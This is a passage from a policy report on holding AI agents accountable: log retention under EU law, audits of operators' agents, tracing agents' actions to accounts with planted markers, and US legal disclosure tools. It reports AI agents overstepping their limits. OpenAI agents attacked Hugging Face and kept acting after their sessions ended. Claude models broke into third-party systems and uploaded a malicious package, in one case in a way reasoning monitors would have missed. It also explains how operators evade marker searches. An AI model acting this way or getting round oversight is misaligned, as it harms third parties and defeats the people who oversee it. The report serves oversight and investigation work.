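Even after the relevant date, a company that lawfully sold one unit of a system before that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Agents change often, so how long one stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model or a new tool counts as a significant change. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for products where sector rules give equal protection. That power doesn't cover Article 26, so a manufacturer's logging duties could shrink while its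 customer's stayed the same.

The duties would not apply to most agents in this report's examples, since buying gloves or trading tokens is not a listed use. Article 12 also leaves the contents of the log largely open. It specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, and it does not require hash chains or an outside witness. Technical standards may eventually supply these details, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

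Six months is a short time to keep logs for an investigation. If the delay between an agent's action and an investigator's request for the log averages one year and follows an exponential distribution (many short delays and a few very long ones), 61 per cent of requests, or e^(−0.5), arrive more than six months after the action. The share that arrive more than five years after it is 0.7 per cent, or e^(−5).

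EU financial law already uses the longer period, requiring investment firms to keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. Since January 2018, they have also had to report which person or algorithm in the firm made an investment decision and which was responsible for executing it. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the firm must give each algorithm a label unique to its code or strategy, use that label consistently and never assign it to another algorithm. A supervisor who notices odd trades can group them by label and ask the firm about each algorithm involved.

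The label would work for agents with some changes. A trading algorithm's code largely determines what it does, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions and memory, so a change to any of these would need a new version number. The reporting system would be harder to copy, because investment firms need a licence and report under their own identifiers, while anyone can start a purchasing agent.

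### Retention, privacy and cost

An agent's log may contain a customer's medical details, or emails from people who have never heard of the operator. EU data protection law limits records about people to what their purpose requires, and requires deletion once that purpose has passed. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs gives way where data protection law provides otherwise, and the EU restated in the Omnibus that privacy law applies to personal data handled under the Act. Operators can keep data to meet a legal duty or for an actual legal claim, but the possibility of a future investigation is a weak reason to keep every email for years.

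Append-only logs make the conflict worse, because deleting a record would break the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz want record formats that let an operator register only a hash and keep the content elsewhere. The operator can then delete the content on time, and the log can still be verified.

A bare hash may still identify someone. There are about a billion possible nine-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in about a second to find the match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, and deleting that value when it deletes the content.

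Even then, the log shows that something happened at a particular time. Like a shared agent identifier, the trace identifier can also link one user's activity across services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the trace identifier so that only auditors can read it, or using a different one for each service where nobody needs to match them.

Storage is cheap if the operator avoids duplication. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent jobs a day, each with 100 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of text at four bytes per token. Each job then produces 0.8 megabytes of new text. The software running the agent usually sends the whole history to the model at every step, so saving each request in full stores the first step's text 100 times and takes up about 40 megabytes per job. The table uses a price of $20 per terabyte per month, one kilobyte per action record and half a megabyte per screenshot.

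| What the company keeps | Per day | Total after six months | Monthly cost at that size | Total after five years | Monthly cost at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action records only | 1 GB | 0.2 TB | $4 | 1.8 TB | $37 |
| All text, stored once | 8 GB | 1.5 TB | $29 | 15 TB | $290 |
| Every model request in full | 404 GB | 74 TB | $1,500 | 740 TB | $14,800 |
| A screenshot of every step | 500 GB | 92 TB | $1,800 | 910 TB | $18,300 |

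Those requests add up to about 10 million input tokens per job. Anthropic charges $8 per million for Claude Fable 5.2, so a single job would cost about $80 before any discount for repeated text. That would cover more than two months of storage for all the text from the past half-year. An operator's claim that it has no text logs because storage is too expensive therefore deserves some scepticism, though the claim is more plausible for screenshots.

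Protecting and searching the records costs more than storing them, as the computing bill for the OpenAI inquiry shows. Keeping records longer also makes a theft more harmful, because a thief can copy five years of emails instead of six months' worth.

Operators should keep different parts of the record for different periods. Records of actions, permissions and payments take up little space and contain less private material, so five years, as in securities trading, seems reasonable. Operators could delete full text after six months to a year, unless a complaint or official request has put deletion on hold. They can keep the hashes longer. If a counterparty has kept its copy of a message and the random value the operator used to hash it, an investigator can still check that copy against the log after the operator has deleted its own.

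## Auditing a deployment before anything goes wrong

An operator can keep excellent logs of 40 agents and fail to log another. An audit can reveal the unlogged agent while outside records still exist and the staff who set up the agents can still explain them.

Suppose an outside auditor visits the sourcing company a month before its agent orders 400 boxes of gloves. The company says it has 40 agents, which together take about a million actions a month. The auditor wants to know whether an investigator could later reconstruct any of those actions, and whether the company could stop an agent that went wrong.

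### From the list of agents to the stop button

The auditor starts with the company's list of its agents. Each entry should give an agent's accounts, keys and wallets, and name a current employee who is responsible for it. The model provider, the cloud host and the bank are then asked to send their own records directly to the auditor, so that the company cannot edit them. If the listed agents account for $18,000 of a $21,000 model bill, the other $3,000 may come from an unlisted agent. The provider's breakdown by key will usually show whether it does. An agent that an employee pays for with a personal card won't appear on the company's bills, so the auditor should also check expense claims and the company's network traffic.

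Next, the auditor collects actions that outsiders recorded, such as orders in a shop's system or payments on a public ledger, and tries to trace each one to a log entry, an instruction and a person. This finds actions missing from the log. The auditor can also send test enquiries under an invented name, as researchers did with company formation agents, and check that the log contains them.

It helps to record whether each trace reaches the exact action or only the agent. In the OpenAI inquiry, Wijk and colleagues traced 99 messages to an agent but could match only 93 of them to the exact action. An auditor who can identify the agent behind a payment but not the action still doesn't know what prompted the payment.

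In the third test, the auditor instead starts from the log, picking entries and asking the counterparties to confirm them, which exposes false entries. The auditor should look up the counterparties' contact details independently, because a company that invents an order can also supply contact details for a fake customer who will confirm it.

For this test, the company should give the auditor the root hash of its log before the auditor draws the sample, so that staff cannot alter an awkward entry afterwards without detection.

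The auditor then picks an agent and, with management's consent but no warning to the team running it, asks staff to stop the agent and freeze its funds. Afterwards the auditor tries the agent's old credentials and attempts a small payment from its wallet, both of which should fail. If the agent's software holds the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the company may find that it can stop the agent but can't reach the money.

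Stopping an agent may not stop the programs it has started. Wijk and colleagues found a message that an OpenAI agent's background program had posted about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The transcript may have been incomplete, but the auditor should still watch for activity for several hours after stopping an agent. Another OpenAI agent found that a token had expired and considered making a new one, so the auditor should also look for new credentials.

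Agents also need a safe way to abandon a task. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The auditor times every step. If an agent can spend £200 a minute and a freeze takes 45 minutes, the company could lose £9,000 before the freeze takes effect. If tracing an order takes three weeks and the host deletes its logs after two, the trace will fail in a real case. At least one stop test should take place at a weekend, since the attack on Hugging Face was busiest on a Saturday.

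### What 300 clean actions prove

Suppose the auditor traces 300 randomly chosen actions and every trace succeeds. If a share p of all actions would fail the test, and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. A company with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore pass less than one time in 20. Auditors express this by saying that the rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. To find the limit for any clean sample, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

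p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. If only 180 of the 300 counterparties reply, and all 180 confirm the record, the limit is about 1.7 per cent. That limit applies only to the kind of counterparty that replies, and those that did not reply may include some that were invented.

The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only half, finding none in a sample of 300 limits the true rate to 2 per cent rather than 1. The sample should also come from many agents and days, because 300 actions from a single run may all share the same fault or all be free of it.

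Even if the auditor finds no problems in the sample, up to one per cent of actions could still be faulty, which is 10,000 a month in a deployment that takes a million. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, or 100 actions a month, the auditor would need about 30,000 traces with no problems.

### Rare and hidden conduct

A small random sample will probably miss rare events. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs of its models, and the company eventually searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. If each run produced one transcript, a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1 in 230,000 chance of including any of the seven. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, an auditor would have to read more than a third of the collection.

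Anthropic instead chose transcripts by risk. It first searched about 141,000 in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August, staff were gathering material for an outside review by METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate OpenAI. They noticed the omission before METR had read anything, and then found the fourth incident.

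The wider search then began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed.

A search of this kind finds only what its designers thought to look for, and the reviewer can also be wrong. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. PyPI's records would have been stronger evidence of whether the upload was real.

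If the sourcing company deliberately keeps a secret wallet out of its log, no sample from the log, however large, can include the wallet's payments. Only comparing the log with bills and with records from banks and counterparties could reveal them.

The auditor might therefore draw 300 actions at random and choose another 100 by risk. Good candidates for the second sample include the largest payments, first dealings with a new counterparty, actions taken just after a change of permissions, and any action next to a gap in the log. The auditor should report the two samples separately, since the failure rate among suspicious actions is a poor estimate of the rate among the other million.

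### What developers disclose without an audit

Outsiders can learn rather little about most agents from public sources. Staufer and colleagues' *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries (56 per cent). Across all 1,350 entries, the figure was only 15 per cent, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

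Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that 25 of the 30 agents came with no internal safety results and 23 with no information about third-party testing. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations for only four of these: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

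An empty entry means only that the developer published nothing; it may still have run tests. The data stop at the end of 2025. Most of the agents do not reveal by default that they are AI, so a shop may be unable to identify their orders for the auditor. But nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so billing records from three companies would help considerably in finding agents missing from an operator's list.

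### The access an auditor needs

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published proposals for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, they could also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

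Transcripts alone may not be enough for an audit, as an incident at Anthropic shows. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Staff later edited the evidence Claude Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from points within the incident. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

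The table sets METR's four requests against what OpenAI allowed and what two existing legal systems provide.

| Access | OpenAI inquiry | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | US air accident inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models | No, for the main model | The Commission can demand access, including to source code | Investigators can examine and test aircraft and parts |
| Complete records | Nearly complete by the third visit | The Commission can demand documents and information | Subpoena, and a duty to preserve wreckage and records |
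| Staff interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | Articles 91 and 92 do not mention them | Yes |
| Training data | No | Information on request | No close equivalent |

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model without waiting for an incident, either because the documents it has received are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers that refuse access. But these powers apply to companies that supply general-purpose models, so they would not give an auditor access to the sourcing company, which only uses one.

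Air accident investigation is the usual model for a stronger system. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. It could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clear trigger, limit the investigation to that incident and shield some confidential information.

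The board also draws usefully on companies' expertise. Manufacturers and airlines supply staff who help establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions. To encourage candour, US law keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. If the same rule applied to investigations of AI agents, a person harmed by an agent would need other evidence to sue.

The comparison with air accident investigation is weaker for audits, because an accident board normally starts work after a crash. But investigators can rerun an AI model if the developer has kept it, which they can't do with a crashed flight. A duty to preserve the model, its settings and its tools would be the closest equivalent to preserving wreckage.

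Some AI companies already allow outside checks without waiting for an incident. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents they used internally. METR and Redwood Research staff also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found new weaknesses, as METR had at Anthropic earlier in the year. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than checks on one model at its release. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, since a check at release would not have covered the research model involved, which OpenAI did not intend to release.

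An audit of the sourcing company needs much less than METR's full list. The auditor needs direct answers from suppliers, complete logs, conversations with staff, and a copy of each agent to run in a safe environment. Training data matters only in an audit of the company that trained the model.

### Who chooses, pays and redacts

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI picked its own investigators. OpenAI also supplied one of the seven agreed questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The list left out three questions from METR's July proposals: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

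METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Most auditors have no such funding, so the sourcing company would presumably pay its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification of AI into a field of its own that insurers could rely on. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) describes a House bill that would have the US Department of Commerce accredit security auditors for the most powerful models.

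Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but a company could still choose the most lenient accredited one. After the Enron scandal, US law took the choice of financial auditor away from management and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms. Lawmakers could apply both measures to audits of AI agents, or they could have a regulator assign the auditor and collect the fee.

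Some details in a report could help attackers or competitors, so companies have good reasons to remove them before publishing it. One safeguard is to show an auditor the full report and let the auditor state publicly whether the redactions matter. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. Readers still have to trust the auditor's judgment of what is important.

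Arnold and Llerena object to letting a company decide whether outsiders may investigate it. As far as they know, the only outsiders to examine the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". A company that can refuse access can also limit what investigators ask, and investigators who want to be let back in have a reason to soften their criticism.

Wijk and colleagues reply that involving independent researchers early is very valuable, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. They arrived while OpenAI's investigation was still under way and read the agents' raw reasoning, which a court might have taken many months to obtain. Without the agreement, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents were thinking.

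They also had more influence than the terms suggest. On 3 August they asked for a broader set of records, but OpenAI preferred to publish sooner with the gaps disclosed. It supplied the fuller set only after they warned in their next draft how much was missing, perhaps because that warning might be published.

A company can invite a reviewer back after the reviewer has disagreed with it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic then gave METR its August risk report to review. It has also agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. By 23 November, METR had not listed a report on the incidents.

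This is good evidence that voluntary access can produce honest findings at companies with a reputation to protect. But voluntary access doesn't help with an operator who would rather not be examined, and even willing companies negotiate differently once they know what they might have to reveal. OpenAI agreed on the seven questions on 29 July, eight days after announcing that its agents were responsible. A contract signed before any incident could settle the records, access and redaction rules before either side knows which answers would be embarrassing.

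## Tracing an observed action to an account

An auditor can ask the operator which accounts an agent uses, but an investigator with a complaint about an unknown agent has to work back from its conduct to the account. Suppose an agent on a messaging app sells concert tickets that do not exist. A buyer has the conversation and the seller's profile, but can't tell which company's model wrote the replies. The model provider's logs contain the same conversation and the account billed for it, but usually no evidence that the tickets were fake. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in much the same position for about a week in July.

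In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call the task of tracing an observed action to an account "agent attribution". *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses a similar term for a different task, finding the earlier inputs that led an agent to act.

### The ordinary routes and what they cost

Investigators can often reach an operator without involving the model provider. The messaging company can supply the phone number behind the seller's profile and the network addresses used to log in. An address may lead to a hosting company that has a customer's name on file, or to a proxy service that passes traffic through an unrelated household's connection. The buyer's payment leads to a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet.

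Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods are good enough for individual incidents, but they object that every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can investigate them. Eurojust's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2026) reports that over half of criminal investigations already include a cross-border request for electronic evidence. The SIRIUS Project's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* reports that 76 per cent of EU requests to a group of service providers succeeded in 2024, up from 58 per cent in 2018. If the ticket case needs three such requests, and each has an independent 76 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 44 per cent.

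Delay is as serious a problem as refusal. New EU rules give providers 10 days for an initial response in most cases, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, so three requests made one after another could take 30 days. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) notes that OpenAI keeps logs of calls to its models for 30 days by default, and that customers with zero-retention terms have no logs. The logs of a conversation may therefore be deleted before the investigator learns which provider to ask. An early request to preserve them would help, but the provider has to know which conversation to keep.

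The ordinary routes can also hide the size of a fraud. One model account may run a hundred seller profiles, and the victims may complain to different police forces. Identifying the shared model account would show that the complaints belong to one case.

Attribution is much easier inside a company that runs its own agents. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex pass a session number to the tools they start (Steele, 2026, *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*). Steele's demonstration adds this number to the audit log of the company's Amazon cloud account, so staff can tell an engineer's actions from those of an agent on the engineer's laptop. This works because the agents don't try to hide and the company controls both the laptop and the log.

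Agents run by strangers rarely supply anything comparable. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots. In those figures, 97.7 per cent of the agent sessions that Arkose classed as legitimate carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented.

### Placing a marker and searching for it

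Chocron and colleagues propose a shortcut that doesn't require agents to identify themselves. An investigator puts distinctive content where the agent will read it. The agent passes the content to its model, and the provider's log then contains something the investigator can describe. In the ticket case, the steps would be:

1. An authorised party, such as the police or the messaging company's abuse team, takes over the buyer's side of the conversation and sends a message containing a marker.
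2. It notes when the agent received the message.
3. It sends the marker to the model providers and asks them to search a short period around that time, say two minutes either side.
4. Each provider checks the sessions active in that period. A session is a connected series of calls to the model, such as one conversation.
5. If a session matches, the provider looks up the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or hand over the result through legal process.

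An agent that accepts messages is easier to reach than one that chooses its own contacts, because with the second kind the investigator has to predict where it will go next. For example, if the agent is working through a company's computers in order, the investigator can leave a marked file on the next computer and set an alert that goes off when the agent opens it. A wrong prediction produces no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anyone.

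The simplest marker is exact text, such as an invented order reference. A six-character code of digits and capital letters has about 2.2 billion possible values. If 10,000 other sessions each contained one random code of this kind, the chance that any of them matched the marker would be about 1 in 220,000.

Searching for exact text can also help with past incidents, because any passage works if it is long enough to be unique in the period. For example, an investigator could search for a message that a buyer sent the agent last week, if the log still exists.

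A match shows only that a model processed the text, not that it ran the fraud. The buyer may have pasted the conversation into a chatbot to ask whether it looked like a scam, or an investigator may have run the evidence through an AI tool. The provider should therefore check whether the buyer received the model's replies from the matching session.

Exact text is easily lost. Speech-recognition software may mishear a code, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with summaries. A hidden operator can also have another program reword everything before it reaches the provider.

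Meaning-based markers are properties of the content, such as a caller's anger, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page, and are designed to survive rewording. The provider detects them with a classifier, a program trained to recognise such properties from the text or from the model's internal activity.

Any one of these properties will appear in many innocent sessions, so the method relies on combinations. The investigator draws k properties at random from a longer list, keeps the choice secret from the operator and works all of them into the content. The provider reports a session if it finds at least m of the k. Chocron and colleagues want the properties on the list to be about equally common and to look ordinary in context. Each should also carry information the agent needs for its task, so that an operator who removes it makes the agent perform worse.

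### How many innocent sessions would match

Suppose that each marker appears by chance in 10 per cent of sessions, that the markers are independent, and that 10,000 innocent sessions fall within the period. If the rule is at least 4 of 5, the chance that a given session matches is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

The first term covers exactly four markers and the second covers all five. Across 10,000 sessions, this gives about 4.6 false matches. Requiring 7 of 9 markers instead gives about 0.03, or roughly one false match in every 33 searches.

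Using more markers can increase the chance of identifying the responsible session. If the classifier recognises each planted marker 90 per cent of the time, again independently, that session passes the 4-of-5 rule 92 per cent of the time and the 7-of-9 rule 95 per cent of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the markers being independent. Suppose one session in ten is an angry complaint, and each marker has a 55 per cent chance of appearing in a complaint and a 5 per cent chance in any other session. Each marker still appears in 10 per cent of sessions overall, but the 4-of-5 rule now gives about 256 false matches and the 7-of-9 rule about 150, almost all of them complaints.

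Chocron and colleagues measure false matches directly and make no general claim about how often properties occur together. Their results suggest that clustering is a problem. In their test with a hacking agent, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of 28 properties in an unmarked session, or about 22 per cent. If the properties were independent, all seven chosen markers would appear by chance in about 0.003 per cent of sessions. The measured rate was 1.8 per cent, roughly 600 times as high.

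Before acting on a match, a provider could run the same search over a similar period from before the investigator placed the markers. Every match in that earlier period must be a coincidence, so the count shows roughly how many coincidental matches to expect in the real search.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial exchanges of twelve messages each and used about 180,000 as unmarked examples. For web pages, they used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taking 10,000 pages to mark and about 200,000 to leave unmarked. For hacking, they built an agent that attempted 15 practice break-ins, and collected 300 unmarked sessions. They used half of these sessions to set the classifier and the other half to count false matches.

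When nobody interfered, exact codes worked almost perfectly, and the search found every code planted in a conversation or in a practice server's replies. The main risk was that a code would be lost before it reached the model. When a language model first extracted the contents of web pages, each of the eight best types of code still got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

The table shows results for meaning-based markers, with five planted each time. The last column shows the number of errors expected in 10,000 innocent sessions at the measured error rate.

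| Setting | Rule | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 1,060 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 150 |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 360 |

Despite the high detection rates, a list of 150 innocent customers and one fraudster is of limited use. Stricter rules shorten the list. Requiring 6 of 9 markers in conversations cuts false matches to 20 per 10,000 and finds 79 per cent of marked sessions. For web pages, requiring 6 of 7 markers gives 23 false matches per 10,000 and finds 77 per cent. Large providers may have millions of sessions running at once, and at the conversation rate, a million sessions would produce 2,000 false matches.

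A second round with newly drawn markers would help more than a stricter rule. Suppose the same 10,000 accounts each have one conversation per round. If the rounds are independent, the expected number of innocent accounts that match twice under the 6-of-9 rule is 10,000 × 0.002², or 0.04. The fraudster's account would match twice about 62 per cent of the time. In practice more innocent accounts could match twice, because an account that handles complaints all day might well match in both rounds, and one that runs thousands of conversations has thousands of chances to match.

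Operators who tried to avoid detection through general rewording had little success except in conversations. An operator who knew the full list of properties and replaced them defeated most searches of conversations but few searches of web pages, which tend to repeat the same information in several places. If a rule requires m of k planted markers to match, an operator has to remove k − m + 1 of them to escape, which is two under a 4-of-5 rule and three under a 7-of-9 rule. Requiring more markers to match in order to protect innocent users can therefore also make evasion easier.

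Evasion had drawbacks. In a separate test with nine markers, targeted rewriting made messages more than twice as long and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would be a problem for an agent quoting ticket prices. In one set of runs, the hacking agent solved 17 per cent of its tasks after targeted rewriting, compared with 39 per cent when nobody rewrote the marked pages. An operator could instead make the agent ignore any conversation that had enough of the listed properties to count as a match, but under the 6-of-9 rule the agent would also ignore 84 per cent of ordinary customers.

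These losses may be smaller for a well-equipped operator. Small Qwen models did the rewriting in the conversation and hacking tests, and a leading model would probably preserve more names and prices. The hacking results are also noisy. In one set of 28 sessions, the agent did slightly better with targeted rewriting than without it.

The detection rates for web pages and hacking may be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more information. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. All the tests used stored data or isolated practice servers, so the method has not yet been tested on a provider's live logs. For now, a meaning-based match is a reason to look at an account more closely, while an exact code supported by matching replies could be strong evidence.

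### Finding the right provider

The method depends on honest providers that keep logs and agree to search them. An investigator who doesn't know which model an agent uses has to ask every provider, and if one refuses, the search is incomplete. The method can't trace an operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers, because no provider receives the marked text.

Many agents also reach their models through intermediaries. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how aggregators such as OpenRouter pass a customer's request to one of many companies that run models. A search of that company's records may then identify only the aggregator, which must search its own records for the customer.

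The chain can be longer than anyone realises. The security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique links and fake passwords through AI services between July and November 2026. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify. The exercise supports one part of the marker method, since Dragos could match each use of a fake password to the exact prompt that contained it, but an investigator can't send a request to a company that hasn't been identified.

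### An account is not a person

Some intermediaries exist to hide their customers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes servers that pool accounts at American AI companies and sell access to people in China, so the provider sees only the relay. The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days, and the count later passed 80,000. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that such resellers take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The provider's billing records therefore lead to the reseller rather than the customer.

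The reseller may still know who the customer is. Most of the relays Team Cymru found run one of two related programs, and the latest version includes user accounts, per-user billing and prompt auditing. If the ticket seller used such a relay, the relay's records might connect the marked message to a paying customer. An investigator would have to get those records from a reseller whose business depends on hiding its customers.

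The named account holder may also be innocent. Team Cymru thinks some sellers of AI accounts may have stolen the login details. Anthropic has accused Chinese AI companies of secretly sending their own customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. In that situation, even the agent's operator would not know which provider held the evidence.

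An investigator should therefore treat the account as a lead and compare its login times, payments and other sessions with the evidence from the ordinary routes. Suspending the account may stop the agent in the meantime, though suspending a pooled account also cuts off everyone else who uses it.

### Who may ask for a search

Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept requests from police, platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure companies and other accountable organisations acting for victims. Providers would verify who was asking, limit the number of requests and keep a record of each. They would run the search internally, so the requester would not see unrelated conversations. Someone would review each match through the provider's abuse process or legal process before acting on it.

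These are sensible conditions, but the list of eligible organisations is broad. A company could mark its own public web pages and ask who had read them to identify a journalist whose agent was collecting evidence against it. Requests should therefore include evidence of harm that predates the marker. Private organisations could be limited to exact-text searches. The provider would then deal with the account itself and disclose the customer's name only through legal process.

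Meaning-based searches need tighter control because the same technique could find people by what they discuss. A government could ask for sessions that mention a protest, a particular district and a request for legal advice, and call these markers. One safeguard would be to require approval by a court or another independent body. As a technical safeguard, before placing its markers, the authority could combine them with a long random value and give a hash of the result to an outside witness. The provider could then confirm that the authority had not chosen the markers afterwards to fit a suspect. The provider should also see the full list from which the authority drew the markers, since a random draw from a list of political topics would still be a political search.

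Even a proper request means examining thousands of people's sessions to find one, and the next section covers the law on this. An exact-text search only checks whether each session contains a particular code. A meaning-based search gives each session scores that may indicate whether the user seemed angry or was discussing an illness. Providers should delete the scores of sessions that don't match as soon as the search ends.

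Searches also give providers a reason to keep more conversations for longer, and stored conversations can leak. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos's fake passwords exposed breaches at three AI providers. KBY Technologies adds that some of the stolen prompts had a setting meant to prevent storage. In another case, a link from one of Dragos's prompts appeared in a workplace chat 24 days later, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. A short retention period with a quick way to preserve a matching session would serve investigators reasonably well and leave much less of other users' text to steal.

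## Compelling disclosure when the agent cannot be summoned

A court cannot order an AI agent to appear, answer questions or produce documents, or punish it for refusing, as it can with a person. The court usually doesn't need to, because the companies the agent depends on hold many of its records and have to obey court orders.

In the concert-ticket fraud, a US investigator would want the model provider's log of the conversation, the messaging company's login records and the details of the account that received the buyer's money. Each requires its own legal instrument, and the law protects private messages more strictly than billing records.

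### Which instrument to use, and when

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that carry or store electronic messages for the public. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains, the government needs anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on what it wants to see. A criminal investigator would usually proceed in this order:

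1. A preservation demand obliges the company to keep the records it already has for 90 days, and the investigator can extend this by another 90. No judge has to approve the demand, but it doesn't let the investigator read anything.
2. A subpoena obtains the customer's name, address, payment details, login times and network addresses.
3. A court order obtains other records about the account, such as when it exchanged messages and with whom. The investigator must give a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
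4. A search warrant obtains the messages themselves. The investigator must show probable cause, which means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, and describe exactly what the company should hand over.

The preservation demand comes first because the later steps can take weeks and some providers delete their logs after 30 days. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that preservation requests also override the customer's use of the "delete" button and temporary-chat settings. But a preservation demand doesn't cover messages that the agent has yet to send. To read those as they arrive, investigators need a wiretap order, which is harder to get.

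An investigator can make an emergency request at any stage. If a company believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury, it may disclose records immediately without an order, though it doesn't have to. An agent's interference with hospital equipment would probably meet this standard, but selling fake tickets would not. Christakis adds that the public knows almost nothing about how AI companies make these decisions or how often they get them wrong.

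The procedure for a cross-border request depends on where the company is. Since 2018, US warrants have covered data that a US provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. Foreign police who want message contents from a US provider usually have to ask the US government to obtain them under a treaty, which can take months, but Britain and Australia have agreements with the US that let their authorities send orders directly to US companies.

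| Who holds the records | What a subpoena usually reaches | What usually needs a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Account name, payment details, login times | Prompts and outputs |
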